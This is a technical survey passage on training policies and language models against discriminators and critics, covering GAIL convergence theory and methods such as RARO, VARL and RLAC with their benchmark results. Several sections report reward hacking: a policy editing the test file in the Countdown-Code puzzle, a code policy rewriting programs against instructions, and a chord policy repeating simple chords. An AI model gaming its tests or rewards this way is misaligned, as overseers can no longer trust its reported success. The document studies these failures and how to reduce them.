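Cai, Hong and colleagues (*On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, 2019) prove convergence for linear systems where the expert is a linear controller that minimises an unknown quadratic cost. The discriminator is trained to find a quadratic cost under which the policy does much worse than the expert, and its objective includes a strongly convex penalty on the parameters of that cost. (A strongly convex function curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere.) The policy and discriminator take alternating gradient steps. If the initial policy is stabilising and the step sizes are suitable,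 they converge to a unique equilibrium, and the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step.

The proof requires a cap on the discriminator's step size relative to the policy's. Each discriminator update can raise the policy's cost, and the proof uses a bound on that cost to show that every intermediate policy keeps the system stable.

A year later, Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, used the opposite order in general environments with finitely many states and actions. They train the discriminator, a parameterised reward function, close to its optimum in an inner loop before each policy step. They assume that the objective is strongly concave in the reward's parameters and that the influence of the starting state decays exponentially. Under these assumptions, four kinds of policy gradient converge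 to the global optimum. For most of them, the error after $T$ policy steps falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. A version of trust region policy optimisation, a method that limits how far each step changes the policy, achieves a rate of roughly $1/T$ when the task includes a regularisation term.

The strong concavity usually comes from a penalty $\psi$ on the reward's parameters, and this penalty limits how closely the policy matches the expert. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

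$$\max_\alpha\big[V(\pi_E,r_\alpha)-V(\bar\pi,r_\alpha)\big]\le\max_\alpha\psi(\alpha)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert and $V(\pi,r_\alpha)$ is the expected total of the reward $r_\alpha$ under policy $\pi$. A light penalty gives a tight bound. But if the reward is a deep network, the penalty has to outweigh the network's own curvature to make the objective concave, and a penalty that strong can make the bound useless.

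*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) shows a different problem with the original version of GAIL, whose entropy bonus can pull the policy away from the expert even after the two match. The bonus rewards randomness to help the policy explore. Suppose the expert and the policy both go left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. The discriminator then outputs ½ for both actions, so it favours neither, but the entropy bonus still favours a more even split. In a one-step task with an entropy weight of 0.1, the game's fixed point has the policy going left about 86% of the time. This doesn't contradict Cai and colleagues' proof, because the entropy term is zero for their deterministic policies.

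To help training converge, Luo and colleagues add a controller from control theory, which is an extra term that pushes the training dynamics towards a desired state. For the discriminator's output $D$, the controller is $-k(D-\tfrac12)$, which pulls it towards ½ with strength $k$. For the policy, the controller cancels the push that remains at the desired state, including the entropy bonus, so that the expert's policy becomes an equilibrium. They use the eigenvalue test to prove that training converges if it starts close enough to the desired state. The proof covers a simplified, single-step version of the task and assumes infinitely small updates and suitably chosen controller strengths.

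The policy's controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the policy is supposed to learn. The practical algorithm therefore omits this controller and only adds a penalty of $\tfrac{k}{2}(D-\tfrac12)^2$ to the discriminator's objective. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even for one step. The penalty does not remove the drift and can worsen it by weakening the signal that opposes the entropy bonus. In the example above, $k=10$, the largest value they tested, moves the fixed point from 86% to about 78%.

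Damping the discriminator can nevertheless help a great deal in practice, even without making the expert's policy a fixed point. In experiments on simulated robots, ordinary GAIL earned an average return of 2,087 with a standard deviation of 187 on a four-legged robot called Ant. With the penalty, the average return was 2,411 with a standard deviation of 21, about the same as the expert's return of 2,408. Adding the penalty to a more sample-efficient variant of GAIL reduced the oscillation on Ant by a factor of around ten.

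### Leaders and followers

In the double loop, the attacker responds to the task policy and never the other way round. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower plays its best response. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that this describes robust control better than a Nash equilibrium does, because developers fix a policy before the world disturbs it. With neural networks, the best return a policy can guarantee can be lower when it moves first than when it moves second, in which case no Nash equilibrium exists.

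A leader can take the follower's reaction into account. Let $f(\theta,\psi)$ be the return of a task policy with parameters $\theta$, let $g(\theta,\psi)$ be the objective of an attacker with parameters $\psi$, and let $r(\theta)$ be the attacker's best response. The leader follows the total derivative

$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi},\qquad \frac{dr}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\theta\,\partial\psi}\Big(-\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial\psi^2}\Big)^{-1}.$$

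The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second estimates how the attacker will adjust and how that will change the task policy's return. In the xy game with a penalty of weight 1 on $y$, the follower's best response is $y=x$. The ordinary slope for $x$ is $y$, and the correction adds $x$. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 9% per step on average with the correction, compared with 5% without it.

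The correction disappears if the game is exactly zero-sum and the follower has reached its best response, because the attacker's objective and the task policy's return then both have zero gradient in $\psi$. This is why the double loop and the two-timescale rule work with ordinary gradients. The correction matters if the follower lags behind its best response or if its objective is not simply the opposite of the leader's. Huang and colleagues' attacker has such an objective, since it also earns reward for environments that a third policy can solve.

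Under regularity conditions, Stackelberg updates converge locally to a point where no small change helps the leader once the follower has adjusted. Huang and colleagues also show that if the follower always has exactly one best response, the leader's return in a Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium. The main obstacle is computation, because the second derivatives form a matrix with $n^2$ entries for $n$ parameters, or $10^{18}$ for a billion-parameter network. Approximations exist, but Huang and colleagues left their use to future work.

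### Optimistic gradient steps

Another family of methods needs neither a leader nor a large gap in learning rates. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures both players' gradients at the new point, and then applies those gradients from the old point, so each player responds to an estimate of the other's next position. In the plain xy game, this makes both players spiral inward. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.990, whereas ordinary simultaneous steps increase it.

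The optimistic gradient method gets a similar effect without the trial step. If $z$ contains both players' parameters and $F(z)$ contains the gradients of both losses, the update is

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\big(2F(z_t)-F(z_{t-1})\big).$$

The difference between the last two gradients is a forecast of how the gradient is about to change.

The standard theorem for these methods has two assumptions. $F$ must be strongly monotone, so that for any two points $z$ and $z'$,

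$$\langle F(z)-F(z'),\,z-z'\rangle\ge\mu\|z-z'\|^2$$

for some fixed $\mu>0$. It must also be Lipschitz, which means that the gradients change at a bounded rate. With a small enough step size, the players then converge to a unique equilibrium, and their distance from it shrinks by a constant factor per step. Unlike the two-timescale theorem, this covers both players' final policies.

Games with states generally don't meet such conditions. Daskalakis and colleagues studied a game with a single state, in which the players' total payoff is the expected reward per round divided by the probability of stopping. Even this game can violate the much weaker condition that gradient steps never point away from the equilibrium. The extragradient method still converged in their simulations, sometimes with oscillations, but they left proving convergence as an open problem.

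*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) claims that two language models trained against each other converge at a linear rate. One is a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, in this case to a mathematics problem. The other is an adversary that tries to rewrite correct steps into wrong ones. The adversary earns 1 if the reward model accepts a wrong step, 0 if it detects the error, and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 for a correct judgement and −1 for a wrong one. The two rewards don't add up to a constant, so the game is not zero-sum.

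Both players also have a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Juneja and colleagues argue that these terms make each player's objective strongly concave in its own policy, and that $F$ is therefore strongly monotone. The second claim doesn't follow from the first in general. Suppose one player chooses $x$ and has payoff $2xy-x^2/2$, while the other chooses $y$ and has payoff $2xy-y^2/2$. Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own number, but gradient ascent from $(1,1)$ increases both $x$ and $y$ without limit. In a zero-sum game, the interaction terms would cancel and the argument would work. In other games, the penalties have to be strong enough to outweigh the part of the interaction that doesn't cancel.

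The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that $F$ is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, so it doesn't close this gap. The Lipschitz assumption is also doubtful near the edge of the policy space, because the slope of the entropy bonus becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. The actual training differs further from the theorem because it updates network weights rather than probabilities, uses PPO on sampled rewards, and trains each player for five steps while the other is frozen. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues write that they do not claim to find the equilibrium. The accuracy improvements they report are a separate, empirical result.

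### The gap to practice

None of these theorems covers co-training two large language models. The two-timescale theorem applies to general finite games, but its bound on the number of episodes grows with the number of states. For a language model each state is a text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. A network also shares its parameters across states, so a weight change that improves one answer can make another worse, and a local optimum may not be global.

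Several of the proofs allow for noise in the reward if it averages out, but not for consistent errors. If a reward model always prefers biographies with exact dates, whether or not the dates are right, the players may still converge, but to the equilibrium of a game that rewards exact dates even when they are wrong.

Developers often use one network for both roles and switch between them with different prompts. The two roles then share weights, so they can't have separate learning rates. Multiplying one role's loss by 30,000 doesn't fix this, because every large update for the fast role also changes the weights that produce the slow player's answers. The theorem requires the slow player's policy to stay almost still while the fast player adapts.

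## How does a policy learn from a discriminator?

Methods that train a policy against a discriminator depend on practical measures to keep the discriminator's score informative, because no convergence theorem covers large networks. The basic procedure comes from 2016 work in simulated robotics. Since 2025, several groups have adapted it to language models, mainly for tasks where there are many good examples but no program can check an answer, or where a program can check only part of what people want.

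### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert, with no reward from the environment. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Its errors compound. After one small mistake, a walking robot may be in a posture the expert never reached, where the recordings give no guidance, so the next mistake is likely to be bigger. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) addresses this with GAIL, which lets the policy act in the environment during training and scores whatever it does there.

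The discriminator $D(s,a)$ takes a state and an action and outputs the probability that the pair came from the policy. (These labels are the reverse of a GAN's.) The objective is

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\max_D\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]\Big)-\lambda H(\pi)\Big\},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert, $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. Training repeats four steps:

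1. The policy acts in the environment and produces a batch of states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises $D$ on the policy's pairs and lowers it on the expert's.
3. Each of the policy's pairs receives the reward $-\log D(s,a)$ from the updated discriminator. The value of an action is the expected sum of these rewards from that point on.
4. The policy takes one step of trust region policy optimisation towards actions with higher values.

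The sum in step 3 protects against compounding errors. An action that looks like the expert's but leads to a fall gets a low value, because the discriminator easily distinguishes the states that follow from the expert's. If the discriminator is always at its best response, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its own distribution of state–action visits and the expert's. Without the entropy bonus, the minimum is reached when the policy imitates the expert exactly.

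Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with recordings of about 50 state–action pairs each. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on Reacher, where it needed fewer recordings. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as ordinary reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert on the true reward. Ho and Ermon used an entropy bonus only on Reacher, so the drift that C-GAIL corrects did not affect the other tasks.

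### When the discriminator is too good

If the discriminator can't tell the policy's action from the expert's, then $D=0.5$ and the reward is $-\log 0.5\approx0.69$. If it is 99% sure that the action came from the policy, the reward is $-\log 0.99\approx0.01$.

Policy gradients depend on differences between rewards, so a low reward is not a problem in itself, but the differences also shrink as $D$ approaches 1. Suppose a better action lowers the discriminator's log-odds by 1. Starting from $D=0.5$, the reward rises from 0.69 to 1.31. Starting from $D=0.99$, it rises from 0.010 to 0.027, so the same improvement raises the reward by about one thirty-sixth as much.

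GAIL's policy step partly hides this effect, because a trust region method sets its step length by how far the policy may move, not by the size of the reward. The effect matters more when the discriminator's reward is combined with a term of fixed size, such as a KL penalty, an entropy bonus or a second reward. In practice, therefore, a policy usually learns more from a discriminator that still makes mistakes, even though the convergence proofs keep the discriminator close to its best response.

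### Comparing answers in pairs

A discriminator that scores one answer at a time also becomes less useful when the policy is good. Its verdicts become nearly random, so equally good answers can receive rewards of 0 or 1. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, encountered this problem while training language models to reason using only expert answers. Their method, RARO, gives the discriminator a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the task policy. The discriminator reasons in text, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. This model, which the paper calls a critic, is a discriminator because its reward depends on who wrote the answer, not on finding a flaw.

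On RARO's mathematics tasks the rewards are:

| Verdict | Discriminator | Task policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

The discriminator does best by choosing a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. The policy then earns a steady 0.6 for an answer as good as the expert's, instead of a random 0 or 1. The two rewards for a tie add up to 1.15, so the game isn't constant-sum, and both players do better with a tie than with a random guess.

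Allowing ties creates a new way for training to fail, because a discriminator that can no longer distinguish answers can return a tie every time. All answers to a question then earn 0.6, none beats the group's average, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. This happened when Cai and colleagues removed the discriminator's reasoning and had it output a verdict immediately. Accuracy on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, ended at 35.9%, about the same as supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers (35.7%). The full method reached 41.3%, with ties levelling off at around 70% of verdicts.

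RARO uses one network as both policy and discriminator and trains the two roles in the same batch. The weights on the two losses, rather than separate learning rates, give some control over which role improves faster. On DeepMath, the discriminator's loss had eight times the weight of the policy's. A training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, and RARO also needed more steps.

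Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. In Countdown, which requires combining four integers to make 24, the smallest model solved 54.4% of the puzzles, compared with 40.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% after reinforcement learning with a program that checked the result. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative without a checker and 66.2% for training with one. In poetry, GPT-5 chose the model's poems over published ones in 25.0% of comparisons, up from 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

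The mathematics results are limited evidence about tasks without a checker. The expert answers in DeepMath are only final answers, so the discriminator cannot tell the policy's answer from the expert's when the two match. When they differ, it has to work out which is right, but it is given that one of them is the reference. Comparing the two is easier than judging a single answer on its own. Poetry is a better test of the intended use, although the evidence there depends on another language model's judgments of quality.

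### Adding a discriminator to another reward

Developers often have a reward that captures part of what they want. A policy trained on that reward alone may not learn the rest, and a discriminator can supply part of the missing reward.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to accompany a live melody with chords. The policy has to choose each chord before it receives the matching melody note. The policy's main reward came from learned models that score how well the chords fit the melody. The policy hacked this reward by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any melody, which is dull to play with.

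Their remedy adds a discriminator that receives only the chords. $D$ is now the probability that a chord sequence came from real music, and the extra reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is GAIL's reward with the labels swapped. This favours variety because the optimal discriminator's output depends on how common a sequence is in the policy's output relative to real music. If a sequence is ten times as common in the policy's output, $D$ is 1/11 and the reward is about 0.1. If it is ten times as common in real music, $D$ is 10/11 and the reward is about 2.4. The discriminator can't measure whether the chords suit the melody, but the main reward does.

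Wu and colleagues report that a KL penalty did not prevent the repetition. They tested the new policy on fixed melodies, with a second model playing the melody, and with 12 expert musicians. They found that it produced more varied chords, harmonized better and adapted faster than a policy trained with reinforcement learning alone, and that the musicians felt more in control.

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't show where a long chain of reasoning goes wrong. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye et al., 2025) splits each chain into slices of up to about 320 tokens, breaking it where a new thought begins. A discriminator labels each slice as sound or unsound. The task policy's reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus the fraction of slices labelled sound, so a wrong answer gets a higher reward when the discriminator labels a larger fraction of its slices sound.

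The discriminator is trained on two rewards. The first is the usual GAN objective, for telling the policy's slices from reference slices. The second, at half weight, measures how well its labels agree with whether the final answer was correct. This second reward is not adversarial and ties the labels to something other than style, but it is noisy because a later mistake can spoil the answer after a sound step, and a lucky guess can give the right answer after a wrong one.

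The policy in the main experiment was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator. The table gives average accuracy on two editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Plus a fixed discriminator, fine-tuned on slices | 58.6% | 42.0% |
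| Plus a co-trained discriminator | 61.3% | 44.3% |

A fixed discriminator raised the AIME 2024 score by 2.3 points, and co-training added another 2.7, for a total gain of 5. The 2025 results follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues averaged over 30 runs, which reduces sampling noise, but each competition has only 30 questions, so 2.7 points is less than one extra question. Co-training with only the agreement reward gave 59.4% on AIME 2024, and with only the adversarial reward 60.2%. The adversarial reward therefore seems to help, but the gain is hard to distinguish from chance on a test this small.

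Adding rewards lets the policy trade correctness for plausibility, because a wrong answer in which every slice looks sound earns 1, the same as a correct answer in which no slice looks sound.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the rewards instead. Its method, VARL, first checks the answer, for example by running unit tests on a program. An answer that fails earns 0, and one that passes earns $D$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote it. The policy therefore gains from looking human only when its answer passes the check, and its expected reward is the pass rate times the average $D$ among passing answers.

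Using the plain probability $D$ as the second factor avoids two problems. If the reward for passing answers were instead the log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, a correct program with $D=0.2$ would earn −1.39, less than the 0 for a program that fails its tests. GAIL's formula is never negative, but it has no upper limit, so a few answers that the discriminator scores far too high can dominate an update.

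Damani and colleagues tested VARL on bug fixing, story writing and a puzzle with a test that the model could tamper with. In bug fixing, reinforcement learning on unit tests alone raised accuracy but taught the model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. For story writing, a language model judged each story against a human one. Training on this judge alone made over half the stories ominous in tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, slightly less than training on the judge alone did, but its stories stayed much closer to the human mix of styles.

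In the Countdown-Code puzzle, the model must write an arithmetic expression and return a copy of the test file unchanged. With only the test result as reward, the policy learned to edit the test. The hacking rate was above 96% with each of three KL penalty strengths, including zero. This may be because the penalties were small compared with the reward. If the starting model edits the test in 1% of its answers, a policy that always edits it can have a KL divergence from the starting model as low as $\ln 100\approx4.6$. At the strongest setting, $\beta=0.01$, the penalty would be 0.046, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the test.

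VARL brought hacking down to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Hacking began to spread around step 30, then fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to recognise them as the model's work. Suppose 90% of the policy's passing answers are hacks, compared with 10% of the demonstrations (the actual share). An ideal discriminator that looks only at this feature gives a hack $D=0.1$ and an honest solution $D=0.9$. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and hacks always pass, the average reward is 0.18 for an honest attempt and 0.10 for a hack.

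### Keeping the discriminator in step

An untrained discriminator's scores are close to noise, and a policy that optimises them can learn something useless before the discriminator improves. A warm-up addresses this. VARL trains only the discriminator for its first 20 steps. In the music experiment, the discriminator got one update for every five policy updates over the first 200 steps, which roughly matched the two learning speeds. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their discriminator for 500 steps on slices that a stronger model had labelled. Their ablation comes closest to testing warm-up. Training with a fixed discriminator that lacked this preparation gave 56.7% on AIME 2024, hardly better than training without a discriminator, while using a prepared one gave 58.6%. But the prepared version also used the slice format, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra training.

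Later in training, the discriminator can become so accurate that the policy gets nearly the same low reward for every answer. VARL therefore updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. This limit matters more when the discriminator's score $D$ is multiplied by the unit-test reward. If $D$ drops to 0.01 for every answer, a correct answer gets almost the same reward as a wrong one, so the policy loses the signal from the unit tests too.

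After its warm-up, the music experiment used a stricter version of this rule, training the discriminator only when the policy's adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, was above 1.0. If all sequences had the same score, that would mean $D>0.63$, so the discriminator resumed training only once it rated the policy's chords as more likely real than not. Wu and colleagues credit their schedule with reducing oscillation. In their main analyses, Damani and colleagues compare KL penalties, discriminator inputs and ways of combining rewards, but not training with and without the threshold, so the threshold's separate contribution is unclear.

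A discriminator can also stop recognising an old trick if it trains only on the policy's latest answers. The policy can then return to that trick, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle. A replay buffer stores old answers and mixes them into the discriminator's training data, so the discriminator has to do well against a mixture of past policies. RARO draws half of the discriminator's examples from all past answers. VARL draws half from recent passing answers and half from a random sample of all passing answers so far.

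RARO provides the clearest evidence for replay. Without it, the discriminator's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the discriminator eventually output a tie for every comparison. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop in the ablations. Removing the pairwise comparison lowered accuracy to 36.9%, removing the tie option to 38.6%, and using separate networks to 39.4%. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points from the choice of test questions alone, so the last two differences could be chance. Rewards in RARO's poetry training oscillated even with the replay buffer, so replay doesn't guarantee stability.

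Gating by a check addresses a different failure, in which the policy collects reward for answers that look right but are wrong. Damani and colleagues compared gating with adding the check's reward to the discriminator's. The two methods performed similarly in bug fixing, where small edits and correct programs tended to occur together. Adding the rewards did worse in Countdown-Code, because a hacked answer still earned 1 from the test even when the discriminator gave it nothing. VARL also trains the discriminator only on answers that pass the check. Otherwise the discriminator could score well by spotting obvious errors, which the check already catches, and learn little about the differences among correct answers. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that these measures reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

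### Resemblance and quality

A discriminator rewards outputs that resemble the reference data, which improves quality only in ways the discriminator can detect. Damani and colleagues trained one bug-fixing policy on the discriminator's reward alone. It learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its accuracy did not improve. The size of an edit is visible in the text, but a classifier has to infer whether the program runs correctly. RARO's discriminator did raise accuracy without a separate check, but it could reason at length and compare answers with the reference answer.

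The discriminator can also rely on a difference that doesn't matter. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Giving it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and the stories better. The developers therefore decide which kinds of resemblance count, and the discriminator can't detect a flaw that the summary leaves out.

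Even a close match may show only that the style is similar. Liu and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell the reasoning style of Google's Gemini from DeepSeek's, and trained a policy against it. Human experts could tell the policy's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before training, but only 55.9% of the time afterward, which is close to chance. The policy successfully imitated Gemini, but this result doesn't show whether its reasoning improved.

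The discriminator rewards a policy for matching the reference data, including its faults. A policy that matched the Countdown-Code demonstrations perfectly would tamper with the test in 10% of its answers, and the discriminator would have no basis for penalizing it. Improving on the reference data can reduce the policy's reward for the same reason. If RARO's policy writes a better poem than the human poet, the discriminator still earns its full reward by picking the human's poem, and the policy gets none.

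## How does a policy learn from a critic that looks for flaws in its answers?

A validator has to confirm any flaw the critic identifies, so the critic gets no reward just for detecting that an answer differs from the reference data. The main test of this arrangement so far is *RLAC*, which uses both biographies and computer programs.

### One check in place of many

Open-ended tasks have many requirements. Every claim in a biography has to be true, and a program has to handle every valid input. Let $C(x)$ be the set of requirements for prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if answer $y$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is fully correct if the product of all these values is 1. Since each value is 0 or 1, the product equals the smallest of them:

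$$\prod_{c\in C(x)}R(x,y,c)=\min_{c\in C(x)}R(x,y,c).$$

Passing every requirement is therefore the same as passing the worst one. A critic $\pi_c$ that reads the answer and proposes one requirement can take over the search for the minimum, which turns the task into a game:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;c\sim\pi_c}\big[R(x,y,c)\big].$$

This game has the same solution as the original problem if the critic finds a violated requirement whenever there is one. Real critics miss some. If the critic finds a flaw in a fraction $h$ of flawed answers, the policy's expected reward is

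$$1-h\cdot\Pr(y\text{ is flawed}).$$

If $h$ is the same for every kind of flaw, the policy still does best by making no errors, and a low $h$ only weakens the training signal. An uneven $h$ is worse: if the critic catches 60% of wrong dates but never a wrong birthplace, getting birthplaces right earns the policy no extra reward.

Suppose a biography makes ten claims and one is false. The table compares its average reward with that of a biography with no errors:

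| What the validator checks | Flawed biography | Clean biography | Gap | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim picked at random | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One claim picked by a critic with a 60% hit rate | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| All ten claims, reward is the share that are true | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| All ten claims, reward only if all are true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Multiplying the rewards by six would widen the gap for random checks too, but those checks would still miss the false claim nine times out of ten. Exposing it takes ten random checks on average, compared with 1.7 checks by the critic.

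A perfect critic isn't ideal early in training because it would fail nearly every answer, leaving the policy with almost no passing answers to prefer. The untrained Qwen3-8B model makes about 12 false claims per eight-sentence biography. A critic that sometimes misses errors lets some answers through, probably more often those with few errors. *RLAC* reports a similar trade-off. Letting the critic propose more flaws per answer exposes more real ones, but fewer answers then pass, which leaves fewer examples to learn from.

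### How both models learn from the verdicts

The policy and the critic start as copies of the same language model. In each round, the policy writes ten biographies of each person, and the critic makes four proposals about each biography. Each proposal gives a sentence number and a suspect claim of at most eight words. The validator first checks whether the sentence makes this claim, then looks the claim up in Wikipedia.

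The verdicts separate biographies that passed every check, $y^+$, from those that failed at least one, $y^-$. The policy learns from pairs of the two through DPO, by lowering

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a recent copy of the policy. The loss falls as the policy makes $y^+$ more likely relative to $y^-$. The critic has the same loss, with proposals in place of biographies. Its positive examples are claims that the validator found to be false, and its negative examples are claims that were true or that the biography never made.

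The validator for code can't look up a new program's bugs in an encyclopedia, so it compares the policy's program with a reference solution. The critic proposes an input, and the validator runs both programs on it and compares the outputs. Another language model wrote the reference solutions, and the experiment used only those that passed the dataset's own tests.

One of the coding problems shows what the critic learns. The policy had to write a function that resizes a drawing canvas, but its program returned a blank canvas of the new size and lost the drawing. Before training, the critic proposed resizing an empty canvas, where this bug makes no difference. After training, it proposed enlarging a canvas with four filled pixels, which exposes the bug.

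The critic earns the same reward for any confirmed flaw, so training doesn't favor finding important ones. A wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong profession. The critic can also earn reward from the validator's mistakes. If a reference solution mishandles some unusual input, the critic can learn to propose such inputs, and the policy then loses reward for correct programs. Even more easily, the critic could attribute a false claim to a biography that doesn't contain it, which the validator's first check is meant to prevent.

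### Fewer checks for similar accuracy

The main measure for biographies is FactScore, the share of a text's claims that are correct according to Wikipedia. *RLAC* trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B, with claims averaged per biography:

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | FactScore | Checks during training |
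|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Validator checks every claim (FactTune-FS) | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Co-trained critic (RLAC) | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The co-trained critic needed 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS. Most of this saving arises because an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 claims and the critic proposes only four of them for checking. For four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 claims, it needed 4.4 times fewer checks. In a separate test on medical topics with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the critic needed 6.8 times fewer checks and reached a FactScore of 0.955, compared with 0.945 for checking every claim.

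The evidence for better accuracy is weaker than the evidence for greater efficiency. The lead of 0.022 in the table is not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs with Qwen3-4B, which was about 0.02 for each method. Over three runs, that model averaged 0.831 with the critic and 0.793 with exhaustive checking. The critic also takes time to become useful. In the Qwen3-8B run, FactScore first fell from 0.653 to 0.641 because the untrained critic mostly proposed minor errors or disputed true claims.

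For programming, the comparison is with two versions of AceCoder, an earlier method. One version rewards programs for passing a fixed set of tests, and the other uses a reward model. The scores are averages over several coding benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Fixed tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
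| Co-trained critic | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The version trained with the critic used 2,000 problems, about 9% of the data available to the other methods, and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. These tests take little compute, so running fewer of them matters less than it does for fact-checking. The critic's advantage is that it can propose inputs missing from a fixed set of tests, and no finite set covers every way a program can fail. Still, its average lead over fixed tests is under one point, and the runs were not repeated, so it is unclear how much of that lead is chance.

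All of these gains depend on the validator. When *RLAC* replaced the validator's verdicts with random labels, Qwen3-4B's FactScore fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. Random labels carry no information, so this result doesn't show how much ordinary error the method can tolerate. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLAC more realistically, on tasks about human behaviour, where no external check exists. A frozen copy of the starting model gave the verdicts. Accuracy rose by between 1.5 and 10.6 points on three of four benchmarks, but fell by 1.2 points on a task that asks whether a speaker is being funny.

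### When the critic stops learning

Training the critic takes extra compute and is optional in *RLAC*'s algorithm. *RLAC* measures the benefit of this training by comparing a critic trained alongside the policy with one that kept its starting weights.

In the programming task, the frozen critic's detection rate, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error, fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within a few rounds. The co-trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. A falling rate doesn't prove that the policy is evading the critic, because a better policy also leaves fewer bugs to find. But the policy trained against the frozen critic hardly improved, rising from 91.5% to 92.1% on the HumanEval benchmark, while the policy with a co-trained critic reached 93.3%. The frozen critic's tests also became slight variations of earlier ones, and the policy avoided them by simplifying its programs instead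 of fixing the bugs. The difference in final scores is weaker evidence than the detection rates, because 1.2 points is two of HumanEval's 164 problems.

In the biography task, the validator soon found that about 81% of the claims the frozen critic disputed were true. This share rose more slowly for the co-trained critic, reaching about 60% by round 16. The biographies still contained errors, but not ones the frozen critic could recognise.

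Nevertheless, the policy trained against the frozen critic had the higher FactScore:

| Critic (Qwen3-4B) | Correct claims | False claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
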